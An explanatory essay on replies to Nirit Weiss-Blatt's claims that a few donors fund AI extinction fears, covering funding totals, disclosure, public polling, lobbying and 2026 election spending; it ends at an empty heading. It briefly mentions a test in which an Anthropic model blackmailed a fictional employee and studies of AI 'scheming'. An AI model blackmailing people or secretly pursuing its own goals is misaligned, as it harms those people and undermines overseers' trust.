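# How AI safety advocates and other critics have answered Nirit Weiss-Blatt

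## What Weiss-Blatt claims about the money behind AI fears

Nirit Weiss-Blatt is a communication researcher who studies how the press covers technology. She was a visiting research fellow at the University of Southern California and wrote *The Techlash and Tech Crisis Communication*, a book on how the public turned against the big technology companies. She now writes the newsletter *AI Panic* and articles for the technology site Techdirt. She argues that a few rich donors funded the organisations that made human extinction from AI a mainstream topic, and that journalists rarely tell their readers about this funding.

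Weiss-Blatt's early criticism was about evidence rather than money. In April 2023, in *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, she attacked an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, that asked AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months. She complained that the letter offered rhetorical questions and no evidence. A year later, *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) argued that extreme rhetoric pushes lawmakers towards rules that would stifle useful inventions. The paper also granted that algorithmic systems "can pose real threats" and that many critics of AI argue soberly. Weiss-Blatt objects to one fear in particular and to the network that promotes it.

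That fear is of existential risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. In the usual version of the argument, a system far more capable than people pursues goals that differ from theirs, and humanity dies as a side effect. Some researchers estimate the probability of this, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) mentioned figures of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher. The article covered the alarm that spread online in September 2026 after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, published a resignation post.

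Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers. It took formal shape in 2012, when the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill and two colleagues launched the Centre for Effective Altruism. The public first knew it for malaria nets and other cheap ways of saving lives in poor countries. Its main funder made AI safety a priority in 2016. Weiss-Blatt disputes the view of many outsiders that this was a change of course. In *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, she collects forum posts, some from as early as 2011, in which members discuss showing newcomers the work on poverty and leaving the topic of extinction for committed members.

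Four donors recur in her account:

- Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna are the main funders of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that took the name Coefficient Giving in late 2025.
- Jaan Tallinn, who helped to build Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which collects and assesses applications so that donors can decide where their money goes.
- Sam Bankman-Fried gave through the Future Fund of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, until the exchange collapsed in 2022. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later.
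- Vitalik Buterin, a creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute a large holding of another cryptocurrency in 2021.

Moskovitz and Tallinn, two of the people who fund warnings about AI, were also early investors in the AI developer Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### From half a billion dollars to 1.6 billion

Weiss-Blatt published her first total in December 2023. In *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, she wrote that effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into the "AI existential risk" ecosystem since 2014. She took the figure from the funders' own websites and from public databases of grants. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, and the rest mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller effective altruist grantmaker. She left out spending on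 more immediate problems such as fairness, privacy, disinformation and the effects of AI on jobs.

A year later, *2024: AI Panic Flooded The Zone* put the total at $1.6 billion. An endnote attributes about $780 million of this to Open Philanthropy, up from $735 million in her previous calculation, and $665 million to the Future of Life Institute, which raised that sum by converting donated Shiba Inu tokens into money. The endnote does not explain the remaining amount, about $155 million.

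A post she wrote on X, preserved in a bookmark collection called *Test Information Space*, probably explains the missing amount. In it she mentions two earlier summaries, one of $500 million and one of $883 million, and notes that neither included the institute's $665 million. If the $735 million for Open Philanthropy is part of the $883 million, other funders gave the remaining $148 million, which makes the sum almost exactly right.

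| Part of the total | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, three grant categories | about $780 million | December 2024 endnote |
| Cryptocurrency donation to the Future of Life Institute | $665 million | December 2024 endnote |
| Other funders, probably those she named in 2023 | about $148 million | inferred: $883 million less $735 million |
| Total | about $1,593 million | |

About $665 million of the increase between the two December articles is a 2021 donation that she had not counted before, and much of the rest reflects a fuller tally of grants, so giving did not triple in a year. She also changed her description of the institute, which in 2023 she had said drew nearly 90% of its funds from Elon Musk.

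The two large parts also measure different things. Open Philanthropy's $780 million is the total it granted to others over roughly a decade, while the $665 million is a donation that a single institute received. The endnote does not cover how much of that donation the institute has since spent on advocacy. Weiss-Blatt has documented individual grants. *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) reports that the institute gave $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology, partly for "messaging cohesion" among groups concerned with existential risk. This is the kind of spending she objects to, but it is less than a tenth of one per cent of the donation. Without the donation, her total would be about $930 million.

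Her total for Open Philanthropy also depends on which categories she counts. She adds up "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", "Global Catastrophic Risks" and "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", and treats all three as names for funding AI safety groups. Only one of the names mentions AI, and because she gives a single sum, readers can't work out a narrower figure from it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants suggest how much such broad labels can cover besides AI. Of the $34.33 million it allocated in 2025, about $29 million went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The rest went to biosecurity and to causes far from AI, such as fertility and longevity.

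The $1.6 billion figure also combines research with persuasion. A grant to a university laboratory that studies how to make AI systems reliable counts the same as a grant to a group that lobbies for a ban. This matters little for identifying who funds the field, but it seriously weakens the figure as evidence of who paid to frighten the public, since only some unknown fraction of the money could have done that.

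But Weiss-Blatt's total is now out of date and too low. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running list on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at $400 million in 2025 and projects $1 billion for 2026. The 2026 grants alone would exceed everything Weiss-Blatt counted for the same grantmaker up to the end of 2024.

### Four claims that travel together

Weiss-Blatt makes at least three claims, which people who cite her often treat as a single finding. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, used her work to support a claim that goes well beyond hers.

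**A few donors fund most of the field.** Weiss-Blatt states this outright, and it is the best supported of the four claims. Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute's donation make up about 91% of her total. Some of that concentration arises because she counts effective altruist money but leaves out what AI companies, governments and universities spend on safety themselves. Still, newer figures show similar concentration among philanthropic funders. Coefficient Giving supplied almost three-quarters of the 2025 giving counted in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Its expected share for 2026 falls to a little over half, partly because the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025, expects to give $250 million.

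Weiss-Blatt also wrote in her December 2024 article that following the money had revealed a "top-down movement" and not a grassroots one. A list of grants is not enough to show this, because donors can create a movement or enlarge an existing one, and the financial records would look alike in both cases.

She does have other evidence of planning from the centre. In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism described its own recruitment as a funnel, and wrote that getting a few people all the way through mattered more than moving everyone along one stage. But some of the posts she quotes also describe persuasion. MacAskill wrote in 2012 that newcomers tend to start with poverty or animal suffering, then hear the arguments about existential risk and "often are convinced". The idea is also older than the money. Her count of grants starts in 2014, but by her own account in Freethink's *Media has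 a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long the best-known group warning of extinction, in 2000.

Weiss-Blatt has also conceded an exception. In December 2025, she described Stop AI, a protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area, as a loosely organised grassroots group without the funding that the rest of the ecosystem often has. Her evidence supports the claim that donors made the movement large and professional, but the dates count against the stronger claim that the belief itself started with them.

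**Journalists should disclose the funding.** She makes her fullest case for this in the Freethink article, an extract from a book she is preparing. Whenever a story raises fears of AI out of control, she wants reporters to ask who is giving the warning, what ideas shaped it and "Who underwrites their work?" She wants the press to place the warnings within the networks that produce them, because without that context readers find it harder to judge how credible the claims are. She says she is not asking it to denounce every claim an effective altruist makes. A reporter could accept all of this and still think the risk is real. Her case for disclosure also doesn't depend on whether the movement is top-down or whether the right total is $930 million or $1.6 billion.

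**Public fear of AI was manufactured.** In a November 2025 post on X, Sacks cited Weiss-Blatt's research and argued that public distrust of AI is not organic (Roytburg, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Fortune, 2025). He blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and its "propaganda money". As evidence, he cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, compared with 39% in the United States, thought the benefits of AI outweighed its harms.

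Sacks had been making the argument for months. The notes to *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside, US Steel*, an episode of his All-In Podcast from about the end of May 2025, link to Weiss-Blatt's article on the "AI existential risk industrial complex". Around the same time, he used that phrase in a post on X warning Republicans that talk of AI taking jobs was part of an "influence operation" by effective altruist billionaires. Mowshowitz (2025) quotes the post in *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode*.

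Weiss-Blatt comes close to this in places. She has written of "mass hysteria" and of a "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" that she says captured media coverage and regulation. But her subject is fear of extinction, while Sacks's is distrust of AI in general, including worry about jobs, which her 2023 total expressly left out. She also gives the panic several causes, some of which did not depend on donors. In the Freethink article, she and the journalists she interviewed point to readers' appetite for bad news, the commercial rewards of sensational headlines and a lifetime of films about murderous robots.

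The poll gives little support to Sacks's version. China and the United States also differ in their press, politics and recent economic history, so a gap between them at one moment cannot show what American donors changed. Weiss-Blatt's own newsletter, *AI Panic*, also casts some doubt on that version. In early 2026 she covered a study of which AI risks move people to act, and wrote that years of "human extinction" narratives had "failed to resonate with the public". If she is right, the money won attention from editors and legislators, but the wider public's distrust must have come largely from other sources.

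The Philadelphia Inquirer similarly reported that wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on persuading elite institutions, and recently changed strategy to pay for popular videos. ControlAI, a campaign group, drew just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million. Money can plainly buy a mass audience for the extinction argument, but most of the spending on videos seems to have begun too late to explain the distrust Sacks was describing in 2025.

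### Who has answered her

Few people have replied to Weiss-Blatt directly. Two such replies appeared in Roytburg's article, which covered both Weiss-Blatt's research and Sacks's use of it. A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy defended its grants as nonpartisan work on real risks. Matthew Adelstein, a 21-year-old student who writes a newsletter on effective altruism, disputed both Weiss-Blatt's picture of the movement and the relevance of its donors' wealth.

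Two Techdirt readers also answered her in the comments, though neither questioned her funding figures. Arianity, commenting on the December 2024 article, wrote that fear of AI had spread because of obvious long-term risks and rapid technical progress. An anonymous reader of the 2023 article objected that the people she mocked had been making the same case for more than a decade, including when it paid badly.

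Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and is himself worried about extinction, wrote a far longer rebuttal of Sacks and his co-hosts. Like most of the answers AI safety advocates have given about money, it responds to the wider charge.

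## Does tracing the funding discredit the argument?

Commenting to Roytburg on both Weiss-Blatt and Sacks, Matthew Adelstein said that AI carries serious risks and that even AI developers put the chance of extinction at a few per cent. The fact that some wealthy people agree, he said, "isn't an argument against it".

He is in effect accusing them of guilt by association, which means rejecting a claim because of who holds it or pays for it, without examining the reasons for it. Applied to AI, the faulty argument needs two premises:

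- A few rich donors pay for most of the work on existential risk.
- If rich donors pay people to study and promote a claim, the claim is probably false.

The first premise is broadly right, at least for philanthropic money, but Open Philanthropy's other grants show why the second is not. Luke Muehlhauser (2024), in *lukeprog's Quick takes*, wrote that the grantmaker, where he works on AI policy, had given far more to global health and development than to AI. People do not take Dustin Moskovitz's funding of that work as evidence that malaria is a made-up problem.

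Weiss-Blatt doesn't state the second premise, but she sometimes writes as if the funding had settled the question. In Freethink, she calls extinction scenarios "riddled with holes" without saying what they are, and adds that by now "the validity of the claims hardly matters" because the movement is busy upholding its story.

Her review of the film *The AI Doc* separates funding from argument more clearly. Weiss-Blatt brings up the Future of Life Institute's $500,000 grant to the Center for Humane Technology because the film presents the center's co-founder, Tristan Harris, as standing between the pessimists and the enthusiasts. The grant is a fair reason to doubt that he is neutral. When she disputes the film's factual claims, she uses other evidence. One interviewee says that an Anthropic model learned to blackmail a fictional employee "on its own". She answers that the researchers put strong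 pressure on the model and worked through hundreds of prompts before they got that result. This objection doesn't depend on who funded whom. But the same review introduces Eliezer Yudkowsky as the writer of "a Harry Potter fanfic", which doesn't help readers judge whether he is right.

### When it matters who pays

Adelstein's reply works best when readers have an argument or an experiment in front of them, because they can check it without knowing who paid for it. But much of what the public hears about extinction is testimony. When a researcher puts the chance at 10%, hardly anyone can reconstruct how the researcher got there, so the researcher's independence matters, as an expert witness's does in court. Adelstein relies on testimony himself when he cites the developers' estimate of a few per cent, and a reader who takes that figure on trust has good reason to ask what the developers stand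 to gain.

Donors can affect this kind of evidence even if every paper is honest, partly by influencing which questions people study. Researchers can then end up knowing much more about the questions donors like. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives the example of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network by its internal workings. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

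Donors may also have interests that readers don't know about, such as Moskovitz's and Tallinn's early investments in Anthropic. These investments don't obviously push donors towards alarm. In his rebuttal of Sacks's podcast, Mowshowitz pointed out that a pause in AI development would damage or destroy Anthropic, so an investor would lose from the policy that the most frightened groups want. A stake in the company might instead make a donor gentler on Anthropic than on its rivals, which is still a reason to disclose it.

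Funding probably matters most for how much weight readers should give to apparent consensus. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to warn of a risk if it is serious as if it isn't. Five experts who reached their views independently should then multiply a reader's odds that the risk is serious by 2⁵, or 32. Five who repeat one person's judgement should only double them. If a grantmaker picked the five because they already believed in the risk, and could have found five believers whether or not it was serious, their agreement should barely change the odds. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why hundreds of organisations with a few common donors are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Weiss-Blatt's method can at most return readers to the odds they gave extinction before hearing any warnings.

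Funding is a weaker reason to discount an argument if the donors also fund people who disagree with them. In October 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, asked why organisations like Open Philanthropy fund most of the people who forecast the pace of AI. Mowshowitz replied in *AI #138 Part 2* that nobody else wants to pay for such forecasts, and that Open Philanthropy had also given $863,143 to Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic, to develop a test of how well AI does AI research. Muehlhauser had earlier written that Open Philanthropy funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about fundamental premises, including whether AI poses a catastrophic risk.

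Mowshowitz also conceded a point against his own view. Several projects have put these questions to "superforecasters", people with strong records in prediction contests, and they gave lower risks and later dates than he does. He thinks their estimates are nonsense, but he wrote that he would have become much more confident if they had put the chance of doom at 50%, so the fact that they didn't has to count for something. These forecasters are about as close as the debate comes to a panel that the safety movement did not pick from its own members.

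Weiss-Blatt responds that readers can only make such a discount if someone tells them about the money. She writes in Freethink that when the Future of Life Institute lobbies in Washington for strict rules, reporters can and should mention its huge cryptocurrency donation. Adelstein's reply does not rebut this, because one can argue for disclosure without claiming that an argument is false because of who funded it.

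Her proposal is weak because it covers only the stories that raise fears. Her reason for it, that people are making sweeping predictions under uncertainty, applies equally to an executive who predicts that AI will cure cancer. She grants that the utopian story has flaws too, but sets it aside because she thinks the frightening one does more harm now. Disclosure itself appears practical, since Transformer's article on insularity names Coefficient Giving as the publication's main funder in a passage about how much of the field depends on that funder.

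### Shared donors and the charge of conspiracy

Adelstein's other direct reply was that the reality is "more fragmented and less sinister" than Weiss-Blatt and Sacks make out. Weiss-Blatt's map of the field contains hundreds of separate entities, including university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs. They use similar language, but a donor who picks groups that already agree will get that result without coordinating anyone. To show coordination, she would need evidence of a common plan or of conditions attached to the money.

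Weiss-Blatt has some evidence of coordination. The grant to the Center for Humane Technology was partly for "messaging cohesion" among existential-risk groups, which is hard to read as anything except paying for coordination. But that is one grant, and her wider funding total comes from public records, where a conspiracy would be unlikely to appear.

An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that AI has enormous potential as well as unprecedented risks, that leaders across the political spectrum share this view, and that the organisation supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work". This answers the suggestion that Open Philanthropy spreads gloom about technology, but it does not dispute Weiss-Blatt's figures or address whether the groups the organisation funds act together.

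Muehlhauser addressed that more fully a year earlier, in a post for effective altruists and their neighbours in the rationalist movement. He was correcting misconceptions about Open Philanthropy in general and did not mention Weiss-Blatt, so his is at most a reply to the wider charge. He made these points about its AI grants:

- Most of the money goes to training people and to basic research, and less to advocacy for particular measures.
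- Its own AI staff spend almost no time advocating specific policies.
- The groups it funds often disagree, and sometimes push for nearly opposite policies.

This is good evidence against a single political programme, but weaker evidence against the charge of a top-down movement. Training people is one of the main ways to build a movement, so a donor who mostly funds training could be doing what Weiss-Blatt describes. Muehlhauser also wrote that his organisation works to create other large funders and regularly advises more than 20 philanthropists besides Moskovitz and Tuna. He presents this coordination among donors as healthy.

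The discussion below his post shows how donors can shape a field without giving orders. Muehlhauser acknowledged that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy on AI. He said that other donors would pay for such work and that good proposals were scarcer than money. One commenter guessed that a group could lose its grant for criticising Moskovitz in public, though he offered no example. Applicants who believe this may keep quiet, whether or not it is true.

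Mowshowitz answered Sacks more bluntly, writing after the podcast that the "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex" does not exist. Sacks and his co-hosts had put Anthropic, effective altruists, former Biden officials, supporters of chip export limits and people worried about jobs into one camp, although these groups disagree about a great deal. The hosts also accused Open Philanthropy and Anthropic of advocating a pause, which Mowshowitz said was false in both cases.

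This is persuasive against Sacks, but it does little to answer Weiss-Blatt's narrower claim about a few donors and the groups they pay. Mowshowitz has declined to engage with her directly. Krishnan had said safety organisations should talk to her, Narayanan and Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor. Mowshowitz said he would happily engage with the two men, but he put Weiss-Blatt on his list of people to "silently ignore", accusing her of bad faith without giving examples in that post. He may have his reasons, but his refusal to argue doesn't rebut her claim.

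Stop AI is a better test of the coordination claim than any of these statements, because Weiss-Blatt herself describes it as a volunteer group without the usual donors. One founder had been a delivery driver and spent four months in a homeless shelter. Members repeatedly let the police arrest them for blocking the doors of OpenAI. It is hard to argue that funding produced their fear. The group was also hostile to better-funded people in the field, which would be unlikely in a centrally managed campaign. Its account swore at Weiss-Blatt and the Center for AI Safety in the same post, and called Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, a "pro-extinction murderer".

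Donors can still influence activists they don't fund, though. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that both founders had been involved in Pause AI, a protest group that took its name from the Future of Life Institute's open letter and whose largest single funder is now the institute. So the fear may have reached unpaid activists through people whose work donors support. Even then, nobody was directing the activists, and Holly Elmore, who leads Pause AI's separate American organisation, told Goldman that she threw the two men out because they wanted to break the law.

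Weiss-Blatt's more recent argument about these groups doesn't depend on who funds them. After an attempted firebombing of the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in April 2026, she told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise young, anxious followers even when nobody calls for violence. Both groups condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member. Elmore said that as people learn more about the issue they will find it's "not so easy to paint [all of us] with one brush". She was responding to the general tendency to lump activists together, and Goldman doesn't present the remark as a reply to Weiss-Blatt.

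Some people on the safety side concede much of what Weiss-Blatt says about the network. Transformer describes a community in which funders and researchers work in the same few buildings, and often date and live with one another, so that "groupthink may be mistaken for truth". It quotes researchers who worry about studies of "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own, because a small set of overlapping authors writes most of these papers and nearly all of them already expected very powerful AI soon. These researchers take the danger seriously and want better evidence for it. According to the article, the field depends on a few donors partly because government agencies have shown little interest in funding such work.

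Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, made a similar concession in October 2025. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that the quarrel began when Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture here means using regulation to hold back competitors. Ó hÉigeartaigh rejected that accusation but conceded several points to Krishnan, who had joined in with a calmer post. He agreed that parts of the field had focused too much on very short timelines and very high probabilities of doom, that forecasting had not always drawn on a wide enough range of experts, and that AI safety groups had lobbied and had influenced the previous administration. He added that some might say too much.

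None of this amounts to a conspiracy, and a network this close can converge on the same views without one. Adelstein is right that the reality is less sinister than Sacks portrays it. The groups are "more fragmented" in their policies and tactics, but much less so in their funding and social circles.

### What the public is afraid of

Sacks went further and argued that donors' money had turned Americans against AI, citing the gap between 83% approval in China and 39% in the United States. Adelstein replied that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, and that these fears are "not the ones the billionaires talk about".

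Adelstein gave no figures, but a study from the safety side supports him. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which warnings would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025 they showed these to 1,063 people in the United States. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

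Jobs scored highest, and children also did well. Existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and it reached only fourth place even among 18- to 24-year-olds. The researchers believe that extinction is a real danger, so they had no motive to play it down. But they were recommending a strategy of talking about everyday harms, and the result suits that strategy.

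A ranking like this can't show how frightened people are. Someone may fear extinction and still find a message about their children more compelling. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. But they report that this share has held steady, and that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the open letters and summits of 2023. If the warnings had been creating public fear, both figures should have risen.

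The same paper draws on a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity, while 57% worried about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Women and people on lower incomes were more worried than average. This is a problem for Sacks's argument, because he gives no reason why a donors' campaign should work best on those groups. The researchers suggest instead that people with less power worry more because they already feel that the system isn't working for them and see AI as part of it.

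Weiss-Blatt's newsletter post on the failure of extinction warnings, which Reletter lists, supports the same conclusion. The study she discusses there, *Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?*, has a different title, so it may be separate research. Either way, warnings that failed to reach the public can't be the reason it distrusts AI, and Sacks's argument requires that they are.

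Her narrower claim, that the money won over journalists and legislators, is stronger. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and institutions largely decide the policy. A few well-funded groups can have the most influence under those conditions. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* comes close to acknowledging the problem from within the movement when it argues that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants.

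The study also gives her new grounds for criticism. In two 2023 articles on what she called the "AI Panic Campaign", which Ben's Bites' *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy* summarises, she accused safety groups of testing messages to push a fringe idea into the mainstream. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages openly and recommend campaigning on jobs and children, partly because this could create demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. That looks rather like the bait-and-switch she alleged in effective altruist recruitment, where the bait was malaria rather than unemployment.

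But people were already worried about jobs before the strategy existed. The researchers measured that worry in June 2025 and published their advice in November, the same week Roytburg reported Sacks's complaint about manufactured distrust. If safety groups follow the advice, donors' money may help spread fear about jobs from now on. The low score for extinction may also be out of date, since it predates the alarm of September 2026, when Fortune (2026) described the idea as entering mainstream politics.

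## Does industry outspend the AI safety movement?

AI safety advocates also answer criticism of their donors by pointing to industry's spending. *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, a 2024 Transformer article by a self-described member of the safety community, admits that safety groups had increased their policy spending but says it "pales in comparison" with that of the tech giants. The article counts thirty lobbyists working on AI at Meta alone, and cites research from Brussels showing that two-thirds of the meetings members of the European Parliament held about AI in 2023 were with companies and trade associations.

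The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for safety rules in Washington, made a similar argument from company filings. It reported in *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety* that OpenAI's spending on lobbying rose from $380,000 in 2023 to $1.13 million in 2024, and that Microsoft, one of OpenAI's main backers, spent nearly $20 million over the two years.

As a reply to someone who thinks safety donors have too much power, the argument needs two premises:

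- AI companies spend far more on influencing policy than the safety movement does.
- The side that spends more has more influence.

Both articles reply to the wider charge. Transformer's article answered Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Deborah Raji, who had accused the safety community of distracting lawmakers from present harms such as biased algorithms. The Center for AI Policy named no critic. Searches found no version addressed to Weiss-Blatt and no response from her about industry money.

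The people making this argument have donors too. Coefficient Giving is one of Transformer's, and the Center for AI Policy didn't mention in its article who paid for its own work. But anyone can check the lobbying figures against public filings.

### Lobbying against lobbying

Effective altruists who want donors to give more to politics make the starkest comparison. They compare over $100 million of federal lobbying by the AI industry in 2025 with $310,000 by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which they describe as the largest AI safety 501(c)(4). A 501(c)(4) is a US nonprofit that may lobby freely. Most charities and research groups are 501(c)(3)s, which may lobby only within limits. The industry sum is more than 320 times the other, but neither is quite the right measure for this comparison.

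The $100 million covers the companies' lobbying on all issues. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) lists $26.29 million from Meta, $17.89 million from Amazon, $13.10 million from Alphabet, $9.36 million from Microsoft and $4.9 million from Nvidia. The total also depends on which companies are counted. *Capitol Hill Climbing* (Hillier, 2026) gives $71 million for eight large tech firms, but those five alone add up to slightly more, so the two lists must differ.

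Nobody can work out from the filings how much lobbying money goes to AI. Hillier's *Feeling the Elephant* describes a report from late 2024 showing that Microsoft paid one lobbying firm $60,000 for work on AI, cloud computing, supply chains, privacy, government surveillance, competition policy and two patent bills. The law doesn't require anyone to divide the fee among these subjects. The Center for AI Policy conceded that its Microsoft figure has the same problem.

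Another widely quoted number comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, which reports that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. This doesn't confirm that industry outspends the safety movement, because the total covers any client whose filing mentioned AI or a related term, even "smart glasses", and leaves out the companies' in-house lobbyists. It also includes some of the AI companies' opponents, such as the Recording Industry Association of America, which wants to stop AI developers from weakening copyright and paid its lobbyists more than $1 million.

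The $310,000 figure is too low for the safety side because it covers only one organisation's spending. Open Philanthropy gave $3 million in 2024 to Americans for Responsible Innovation, another 501(c)(4) that lobbies on AI, although a general support grant doesn't all go to lobbying either.

These corrections still do not close the gap. Even if only a tenth of the $100 million concerned AI, the safety movement would have needed more than 30 groups lobbying at the Action Fund's level to match it, and the field has few 501(c)(4)s of any size. The first premise therefore holds for lobbying in the legal sense.

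### Lobbying against grants

Weiss-Blatt never claimed that the $1.6 billion went to lobbying, so the lobbying ratio doesn't contradict her total. Without the cryptocurrency donation, her total is $930 million, or about $93 million a year over ten years, which is close to what the big tech companies spent on federal lobbying in 2025. The claim that safety money pales in comparison looks weak by this measure, and recent grants weaken it further. Coefficient Giving's $400 million for AI safety in 2025 was about four times what those companies spent on lobbying.

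But this compares unlike things. Coefficient Giving gave almost $40 million in 2025 to MATS, a fellowship that trains safety researchers. That is more than a hundred times what the Action Fund spent on lobbying, and most of it pays for people to learn to study AI systems. If training researchers counts as buying influence, a fair comparison has to include the companies' own research, advertising, and gifts to universities and think tanks. Nobody has published a total for these, but it would surely be well over $100 million.

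It would be more useful to compare what each side spends on persuasion, including media work, policy research and events for legislators. The result depends on fractions that nobody outside the organisations knows. If a tenth of Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants went to persuasion and a quarter of the companies' lobbying concerned AI, the safety side outspent the industry by $40 million to $25 million. If the fractions were a twentieth and a half, the industry outspent the safety side by $50 million to $20 million. Both calculations leave out the industry's advertising and spending by other safety donors.

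This uncertainty matters more for Weiss-Blatt than for most critics because she focuses mainly on the press. Lobbying reports don't include grants that pay for documentaries, fellowships for journalists or campaigns to coordinate messages. A safety group could therefore be outspent 300 to one on lobbying Congress and still have influenced how newspapers write about extinction.

### The 2026 elections

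The two sides are much closer in election spending, most of which goes through super PACs. These are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a super PAC network launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single national framework that would override stricter state laws. Public First, a rival network that appeared a few months later, supports stronger safeguards. Its parent organisation, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit.

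| Network | Money raised | Spent on federal races | Main known sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $80.8 million | $37.6 million | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman |
| Public First | almost $30 million by the end of September 2026 | $26.4 million | Public First Action, Anthropic employees |

The industry figures come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a database of tech money in elections. Andreessen and Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm with large AI investments, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Brockman and his wife together gave $25 million. Public First's spending combines $18.49 million by its Democratic arm, reported in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, and $7.88 million by its Republican arm, reported in Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*. The total raised excludes transfers between the network's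 own committees.

Leading the Future outspent Public First by about 1.4 to one, but the safety side was ahead for part of the year, so advocates who still describe it as penniless in politics are relying on old figures. In late June, Fortune (2026) counted nearly $28 million from "pro-safety" groups and $22 million from "pro-innovation" ones. Much of this went on a single Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, was running for Congress. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Public First spent about $15 million to support him and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat him.

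The industry's lead is probably larger than the table suggests. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Leading the Future claimed in April to have raised more than $140 million with its affiliates. That is far more than its super PACs have reported, and one affiliate, Build American AI, is a 501(c)(4) that doesn't have to disclose its donors. Meta also has super PACs, and Sludge (2026) put the company's planned spending at $65 million. If Meta spent all of that, the industry would be ahead by nearly four to one.

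The elections also provided a rare test of the argument's second premise, and the results went against it. Bores lost despite having nearly twice as much AI money behind him as against him, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who also lost. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculated that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future copied, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

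One explanation is that voters had turned against the companies. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, and the campaign finance experts he interviewed blamed public anger over data centres and jobs. Lobbying, by contrast, targets a few officials and gets less attention. In 2025 the Senate passed a measure that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to rivals such as China, but negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it.

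If $37.6 million can buy so little, neither side's total measures its influence. This weakens the reply to Weiss-Blatt and her own case equally, because the reply uses the industry's greater spending as evidence of greater power, and she uses a large sum of money as evidence of a large effect.

### Anthropic on both sides

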